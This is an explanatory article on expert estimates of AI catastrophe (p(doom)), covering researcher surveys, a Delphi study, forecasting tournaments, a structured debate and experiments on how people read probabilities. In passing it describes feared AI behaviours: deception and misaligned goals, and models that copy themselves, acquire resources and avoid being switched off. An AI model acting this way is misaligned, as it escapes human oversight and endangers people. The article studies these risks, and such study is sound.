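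She has since replied to the suspicion that AI Impacts wants to please its funders. She writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find. To reduce bias, the project spent about $100,000 on payments to respondents, and she argues that it would be strange to do that and then feel obliged to bias the results. In 2022 she also sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. The logos made no clear difference to how many people replied, although she hadn't designed this as a careful experiment.

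Sponsors and organisers can influence a survey honestly, by deciding what to ask, and none of this suggests that anyone manipulated the answers. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that their answers differed greatly from the familiar picture of researchers fixated on existential risk. Grace notes that a similar-sized survey from 2025 had a response rate of only 4%, so a large sample does not protect against non-response.

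The two results are compatible, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts' respondents seem to have felt this way. AI Impacts asked them about eleven possible problems over the next 30 years, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other problem.

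Grace argues that the probabilities disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the 2023 answers do disprove it. She doesn't present them as reliable forecasts. In that survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A list of famous people's p(doom)s wouldn't show this overlap between hope and fear, because it leaves out what else they expect.

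The number of people who expect a catastrophe doesn't show how likely it is, especially as researchers read the same papers and news and may share the same errors. Some of their other forecasts have also been inaccurate. In 2023, they gave AI even odds of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, but AI did so within three. That error is a reason not to treat their 5% estimate of catastrophe as a measurement, though it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

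### What 21.5% meant in the MIT and Queensland study

AI Impacts asked about the distant future and outcomes comparable to extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked about the five years to September 2030 and set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. The team, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had experience identifying or managing harms from AI.

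The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. They considered 24 risks but estimated probabilities only for those they felt qualified to judge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk they rated, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

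The highest average probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities". This category covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through malicious users, misaligned goals or simple failure. The 21.5% figure was for a future in which companies and governments add no new safeguards. With practical and affordable safeguards, it fell to 12%.

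"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. These are very different events. Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars to six Hurricane Katrinas, which makes $100 billion less than the cost of one. An expert who thought a wave of cyberattacks might cost that much could give 20% while putting the chance of a million deaths near zero. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

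This helps to explain why the figures are so high. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and even with safeguards they gave environmental harm 12%. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, who considered disasters that would kill around 800 million people, gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates, because people who study AI harms may be more worried than most, and here they rated the areas they knew best. The study does not estimate the chance that at least one of the catastrophes will happen, and adding the 24 figures would not give it, because the risks overlap and a single cyberattack could count under several.

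Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) made the result sound deadlier. It reported in July that experts saw a "one-in-five chance" that AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that could cost millions of lives. This description omits the financial threshold. It also counts merely acquiring a capability as part of the event, whereas the experts were judging the harm that might follow.

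In September, after Hubinger's warning about human extinction, another Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), included the chart under a heading about how AI would kill everyone. The bars showed 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information. The labels correctly described these figures as experts' estimates of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, but a reader who didn't know about the $100 billion threshold would naturally take them for probabilities of extinction. Scribner did warn that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds of extinction, and quoted Hinton's recent remark that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

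The researchers' own publicity was not much more careful. The headline finding on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The researchers explain in the paper that the percentages summarise what experts believe, not how often catastrophes happen.

### Whether a high p(doom) is a sign of group membership

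King, Narayanan and Kapoor all suggested that a high p(doom) had become a way of showing loyalty to the AI safety community. Shendruk treated the term as insiders' jargon. The community does give higher estimates than other people. In February 2026, 59 people at a gathering of leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the median for AI researchers in general.

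People who think the danger is great are more likely to devote their careers to it, so a safety conference should have a high median even if everyone there is sincere. The difference therefore doesn't show that people inflate their estimates to fit in. The same selection happens at public events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered a version of the AI Impacts question before a discussion of the subject. The median was in the 40% to 60% range. An event about AI and extinction attracts people who find the idea credible, so few people would conclude that the audience had been signalling to one another.

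In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give the most detailed account of how such a community might shape its members' beliefs. They study four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities both recruit people and produce knowledge, so the community's moral convictions and factual claims reinforce each other.

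Several of the estimates come from such settings. Open Philanthropy commissioned the reviews of Carlsmith's report, and Bates was competing for a prize. People who share funders, forums and reading lists will share some mistakes, which is a good reason not to count their estimates as independent. Climate scientists also have their own conferences, journals and grants, so these ties are a reason to check the arguments but not evidence that the arguments are wrong.

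Severin Field looked outside the community in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey that asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with the main ideas in AI safety and how they responded to arguments about it. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea at the centre of Thorstad's dispute with Carlsmith. The least concerned experts tended to know the least about such concepts.

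Field sees this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But a single survey can't show whether learning about AI safety makes people worried or worried people go on to learn about it. Knowing the vocabulary could also be a sign of group membership, as the critics claim. Many AI researchers explain the disagreement the opposite way. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of those who answered a question about other people's fears of future AI thought those fears were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Each side can therefore attribute the other's probability to ignorance, but that explanation doesn't fit Thorstad, who knows the arguments for power-seeking in detail and still gives a tiny probability.

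Two other facts count against the claim that people give high numbers mainly to show that they belong to a group. Carlsmith's reviewers moved in overlapping circles, but their estimates ran from 0.00002% to over 77%, which would be strange if their community rewarded a particular answer. And if Hinton adjusted his public number to suit his colleagues, he lowered it.

A better test would be to ask the same people for an estimate twice, once anonymously and once under their own names in front of colleagues. If the named estimates were consistently higher, that would be evidence of signalling. The AI Impacts and MIT studies collected only anonymous answers, and the lists of p(doom)s contain only public ones. Any difference between the two would mostly reflect the different people sampled.

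## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates between sceptics and the concerned

Respondents to the surveys of AI researchers did not have to defend their numbers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on existential risk in general.

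Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and later exchanged arguments with the other group. The institute offered prizes for good written explanations to encourage them to share their best arguments. It graded forecasts about the next few years against the actual outcomes once they were known.

For later years, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock, 2022) had recommended this method for questions that nobody can score objectively. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The reward depended on those predictions. Somebody who privately put AI extinction at 20%, but predicted 0.4% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts, would have scored very well. The method therefore doesn't penalise unusual opinions or directly reward accurate ones.

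The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
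| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by then, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

People who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates themselves. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts. This is a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who predict others' forecasts well also predict events well, and Hadshar mentions some evidence that they do for short-range questions. But the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.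 The superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting one another's. That may simply be because they are a small community whose members often talk.

### The spread within each group and the numbers people read first

The superforecasters' and AI experts' medians differed eightfold, but estimates within each group varied far more. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% would not have put him among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

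The experts were also unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the gap between the groups partly reflects which experts were willing to spend months on the project.

Earlier estimates may also have influenced the answers. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven, of which four were exactly 5% and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. The AI experts' median of 3% was fairly close to the common figure of 5%. However, the list could have held some people's estimates down. One participant, who gave 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the highest sensible estimate and hadn't wanted to go above it. Another recalled that about an eighth of their group had used Carlsmith's steps with their own numbers.

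Nobody knows how large this effect was, because everyone had the same list. The institute could measure it in a future tournament by giving different lists to randomly chosen groups. This is worth trying because estimates in the institute's own survey of the public collapsed when the question changed from percentages to odds. Until then, a new median near 5% only weakly confirms the old ones. The tournament's medians are now among the published figures that later forecasters read.

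### What the teams argued, and why so few people moved

Each team summarised its members' arguments in writing. The arguments for a low risk were mostly practical. Killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. People would defend themselves and be wary of giving AI control of critical systems. Some teams also pointed to the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI.

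On the other side, teams listed ways an AI could kill on a large scale, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and noted that the AI might need to succeed only once. They thought companies would give AI control of important systems because it would be much more efficient, and that an AI might improve itself so fast that people would have only a few chances to get its goals right.

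A survey after the tournament tested whether the dispute came from disagreement about when advanced AI would arrive. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied then raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. This shared assumption therefore left most of the gap in place. When the deadline for extinction moved to 2200, the medians were much closer, at 3% and 7%.

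Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They would find this puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people seek to confirm their existing views when no outcome is likely to embarrass them soon. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

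The first of these facts is weak evidence, since someone who sincerely expected dangerous AI in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence because it suggests that worried participants hadn't realised how many capable people disagreed with them.

Some participants blamed exhaustion, a simpler explanation. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who stayed had to divide their attention among dozens of questions and argue in comment threads, and they had been doing this for months by the time the two groups met.

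### The 2023 debate

The institute therefore tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week debate held in April and May 2023. The researchers wanted to test a complaint, made by Scott Alexander among others, that many people in the tournament had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. The worried participants had also been unused to hearing opposing views. One of them, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought AI was hype.

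The debate had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

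Participants in the debate forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined narrowly as human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. A world in which AI ruled over billions of living people would not have counted.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, with five sceptics raising their estimates and four lowering them. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so not all of this small change was due to the debate.

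Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement, since in a final survey each group's account of the other side's best arguments closely matched what that side had written. The groups also disagreed about catastrophes short of extinction. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

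### The search for cruxes

The main task was to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 and collected forecasts on the 33 that looked best. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and what they would then think of the risk. These two figures determine what they should think if the answer is no, because a consistent person's current estimate is the average of the two possible later ones:

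P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

The best crux was whether METR, the AI evaluation group, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. One participant, given the pseudonym Yael, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%, and would raise that to 30.5% if the answer was yes or lower it to 19.4% if it was no. Another, given the pseudonym Blake, put the risk at 0.2% and would hardly change it either way. The gap between them was 22.7 percentage points, and it would grow to about 30.3 after a yes and shrink to 19.2 after a no.

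Yael gave a yes a 31.5% chance, and Blake gave it 15%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a single probability of about 22.2%. The gap between the two would be 30.3 points after a yes and 19.2 points after a no, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points (0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2). The best crux that 22 people could find in eight weeks would bring this pair about one point closer on average.

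Even that depends on whose probability of a yes is right. If Yael's is right, the expected gap remains 22.7 points, because the possible rises and falls in Yael's estimate cancel out on average. If Blake's is right, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The expected convergence comes entirely from Blake's view that the abilities Yael fears will probably not appear by 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues repeated the calculation for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement. The table gives the median result for five of the questions.

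| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if yes (concerned / sceptics) | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 5.35% smaller |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 2.11% smaller |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | 1.43% smaller |
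| Countries enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | 1.48% larger |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 10.33% larger |

The effects can't simply be added together, because nobody forecast what would happen if several of these events occurred.

The last row shows that if the researchers became less worried, the concerned group would too, while the median sceptic would not change their forecast. But both groups thought this unlikely, and if it didn't happen, the concerned would become more worried and the gap would widen. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put AI extinction at 5% or more by 2030. Like the question in the last row, it was about whether people the group already trusted would change their minds.

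Many of the developments that people usually argue about would not have changed the median person's estimate in either group. These included AI writing several of the most popular phone apps, the US economy growing by 4% a year, and the US government requiring testing of AI systems. The world economy growing by more than 15% a year mattered more, but participants disagreed about its effect. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Such rapid growth might show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, or that people had learned to control it.

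The concerned group gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. AI has already done so. Based on the groups' answers in 2023, however, this should leave the concerned group's median probability of AI catastrophe at about 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%.

The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. However well the participants chose the questions, a sceptic who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% could not expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% without contradicting that estimate.

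The conditional estimates are also open to doubt. Participants estimated the risk of catastrophe if AI were to kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median rose to 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but was 17%, below their starting estimate, when they spent about an hour. Such disasters might show how dangerous AI is, or they might frighten governments into acting, and people answering quickly may overlook one of these possibilities. Concerned participants had also expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered those estimates during the project because of the political response to GPT-4.

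### Longer periods and less extreme disasters

Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

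Participants then estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group's final median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. The ratio falls to less than five when the less extreme outcomes are included, and to 1.3 when the period is extended to 1,000 years. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would cause harm and how severe that harm would be, rather than about whether AI is dangerous.

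In percentage points, however, the groups' forecasts for the period before 2100 were further apart on the broader outcomes (27 points) than on existential catastrophe (20 points). A government deciding what to do this decade would still get very different advice from the two groups.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from starting assumptions that were not about AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of predicted events rarely happen. The concerned participants started from the many species that died out after more intelligent humans arrived, and thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required a long chain of things to go right. Soares and Carlsmith had argued over the same choice of starting point.

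### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

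| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four events reflect a single surprise, which was how quickly language models improved. Together they are therefore probably closer in strength to the evidence from any one question, where the outcome was two to four times likelier on the experts' figures. If the events were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make the combined result about 65 times likelier on those figures, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI.

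The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were also less accurate. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

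The most important result for p(doom) is that forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. This weakens the earlier argument for trusting the low estimates of people who did well at reciprocal scoring. It also makes the superforecasters' record less useful for settling the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a separate doubt about whether a record can reveal skill at judging rare events.

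The check was limited because many questions concerned things that change slowly or unlikely events, and individual participants did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. In September 2025, the institute announced a panel to track experts' predictions of AI progress over time. Repeated forecasts from the same people could show whether they revise their views when they are wrong, which neither the tournament nor an eight-week debate could do.

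### Disagreement about numbers and agreement about priorities

The tournament and the debate measured the disagreement and did a good deal to locate it, but they hardly reduced it. Other organised collaborations between opponents seem to do somewhat better. In a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% reported some change in belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a study together and look at the result. The participants in the AI debate had few new facts to share, so it is unsurprising that they changed their views little after hearing familiar arguments again.

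Still, the debate would have been much harder to interpret without the numbers. Several sceptics said that they were worried about AI, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Had they used only words, they might have sounded much like people who put the risk at 25%. The numbers also showed that some popular topics of argument, such as economic growth, would not have changed many minds.

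Superforecasters and experts may not have needed to agree on a probability to agree on some decisions. After the tournament, participants divided an imaginary $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the different threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each. When they had to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the threats, the experts still put AI first, but the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second.

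## Experiments on how people read and use stated probabilities

Participants in the tournament and the debate could ask one another to explain their numbers. Legislators and newspaper readers usually can't ask the forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that people trust a percentage more than a verbal judgement based on the same evidence. Researchers can test this by giving some people a judgement in words and others the same judgement in numbers.

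### Decisions based on words and on numbers

US intelligence agencies have long shared this worry and mostly express uncertainty in words. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested it on 407 national security officials at two military colleges, most of them US officers at or near the rank of colonel.

The officials read about imaginary decisions, such as whether to send special forces to rescue three hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if so, the soldiers were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read that the chances were 65% and 80%. The officials then rated their support for the raid and for waiting until they had more information, both on seven-point scales.

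Percentages neither increased support for action nor reduced the wish to wait, though they should have done both if they make weak evidence look solid. Among 199 officials who considered only the raid, average support for action fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, a drop of nearly half a standard deviation, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 1,458 people recruited online, support for action fell by 0.45 points across three scenarios. Among the other 208 officials, who considered the same three scenarios, it fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance.

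The drop in support may be due more to how the researchers converted words into numbers than to a dislike of numbers. They divided the probability scale into seven equal parts, so "unlikely" became 35%. But an earlier research review that they cite found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, "likely" about 69% and "very likely" about 85%. On those readings, the officials who saw words would have pictured a 16% chance of harming civilians and a 59% chance of rescuing the hostages. The officials who saw numbers may have been more cautious because they were shown a worse mission, with a 35% chance of harming civilians and an implied 52% chance of rescuing the hostages.

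The experiment is therefore good evidence that percentages don't greatly increase people's willingness to act, but weaker evidence that they make people careful. Both descriptions of the raid also included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. People who repeat a p(doom) often leave out such warnings, as they did with Christiano's.

### Overconfidence when people make the estimates

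In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked 208 of the officials and 1,561 people online to judge the chances that statements were true, such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some had to answer with a percentage and others with one of seven terms from "remote" to "almost certain". After the researchers converted all the answers to a common scale, the officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. The gap was 11% for the online group.

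The main reason was overconfidence. The officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, while their verbal answers were equivalent to only 19 points away. The size of the effect depends on how the words are converted to numbers, and with two other conversions the officials' gap shrank to between 6% and 8%. Most of the effect came from the least accurate people. In the more accurate half of each group, there was no reliable difference between verbal and numerical answers.

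Officials are overconfident whether they express probabilities in numbers or in words. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed about 63,000 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they called a statement "almost certain", it was true 68% of the time. Spending two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants improved the average Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.291 to 0.274, mostly by making people's answers less extreme. That is a small improvement, and the score was still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

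Friedman also found that people tend to overestimate whichever possibility a question mentions. He asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions they added up to 110%.

This may help explain why AI researchers gave AI Impacts a higher average probability of catastrophe when asked about it directly than when they divided 100% among five outcomes. Friedman advises intelligence agencies to divide probability among several possibilities, as the five-outcome question required, instead of judging one alone. His questions were about ordinary facts, though, and the bias could be larger or smaller for very unlikely events.

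### How much accuracy words lose

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saying 62% instead of "likely" adds information or only detail. It analyzed 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers forecast world events between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 questions on subjects such as elections and nuclear tests.

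The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated the Brier scores again. Rounding would not have worsened the scores if the extra detail had been meaningless. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

| Scale used for rounding | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
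|---|---|---|---|
| Seven terms, US intelligence guidelines of 2015 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven terms of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Three levels (low, medium, high) | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| Two levels (likely or unlikely) | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original scores were so good. Suppose one of them gives a 2% chance to something that doesn't happen. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories, raises the Brier score from 0.0004 to 0.0049, which is about twelve times worse, although both scores are excellent.

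Most forecasters lost very little accuracy when their probabilities were expressed in seven well-chosen terms instead of numbers. But the average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about eleven levels of probability, still far fewer than the hundred or so that whole percentages allow. An hour of training in probability and working in a team both helped people make finer distinctions. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

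Most estimates of AI catastrophe are at the low end of the scale, where the evidence that precision improves accuracy is mixed. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts between 0% and 14%, the scores of forecasters as a whole became 3.4% worse on average but slightly better at the median. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more harshly, rounding improved both the mean and the median. Only the superforecasters clearly lost accuracy, and their questions closed an average of just 76 days after the forecast.

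On a scale of seven equal categories, the lowest category would cover Ord's 10%, the 5% median of AI researchers, the superforecasters' 0.38% and LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%. Replacing these numbers with its label would hide most of the disagreement about AI risk. Stating that disagreement requires numbers, even if no one can show that a forecaster can tell a 0.38% risk of extinction from a 5% one.

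### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

King advised describing the danger from AI to general audiences in ordinary words. Experiments with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, show how unreliable such words can be. The panel gives its terms official meanings, such as a probability above 90% for "very likely".

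In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read sentences based on one of the panel's reports and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. Some saw only the probability terms, others could also look up the official meanings, and a third group saw a range of numbers beside the term in every sentence. The table compares the third group with all the others.

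| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, words only in the sentence | Median reading, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences contained no numbers, readers' median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting numbers beside the words reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Letting readers look up the meanings in a table helped much less, so defining p(doom) at the back of a report would probably not help readers much.

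The 33% for "very unlikely" is surprisingly high, and the wording of the sentences may have contributed. The researchers had rewritten some sentences to balance the terms, and half of the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". "Very unlikely" usually means about 8%, according to the review cited in the experiment on hostage rescues. A scientist who calls extinction from AI "very unlikely" could therefore leave listeners thinking that the risk is small or that it is as high as 1 in 3.

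The basic result held up in a much larger study of almost 11,000 people, who answered in 17 languages (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In every sample, readers took the IPCC's terms for likelihood to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that adding numbers to the text doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms, but only from under a fifth to roughly a third. Many people who read "very likely (greater than 90%)" still gave an estimate outside that range.

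Another solution is to change the terms' official meanings to match how people already use them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) used American answers to set new ranges for the terms, then tested them on answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the panel's. This approach would be less useful for AI risk, because no everyday word reliably distinguishes 1% from 0.01%.

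### Whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust

Ord warned readers that his 10% estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Scientists and officials sometimes avoid such warnings because they fear losing the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) used five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, to test whether stating uncertainty reduces trust.

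In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about a statistic, such as an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. One group saw only that figure, a second also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The range had little effect on trust. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty and 4.31 with the range, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report was almost identical, at 4.55 and 4.58. The verbal warning reduced trust in the number to 3.51, a fall of three-quarters of a standard deviation, and trust in the writers to 4.19. The researchers repeated the comparison in their second experiment and did not find the drop in trust in the writers again.

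Readers may have been reasonable to lose more trust in the number when its uncertainty was described in words. The range showed that the estimate was probably within about 5% of the truth, while "somewhat higher or lower" let people imagine a bigger error. A numerical range can show when uncertainty is small, but an honest range for p(doom) would be very wide, so including it would hinder anyone trying to make the estimate look reliable.

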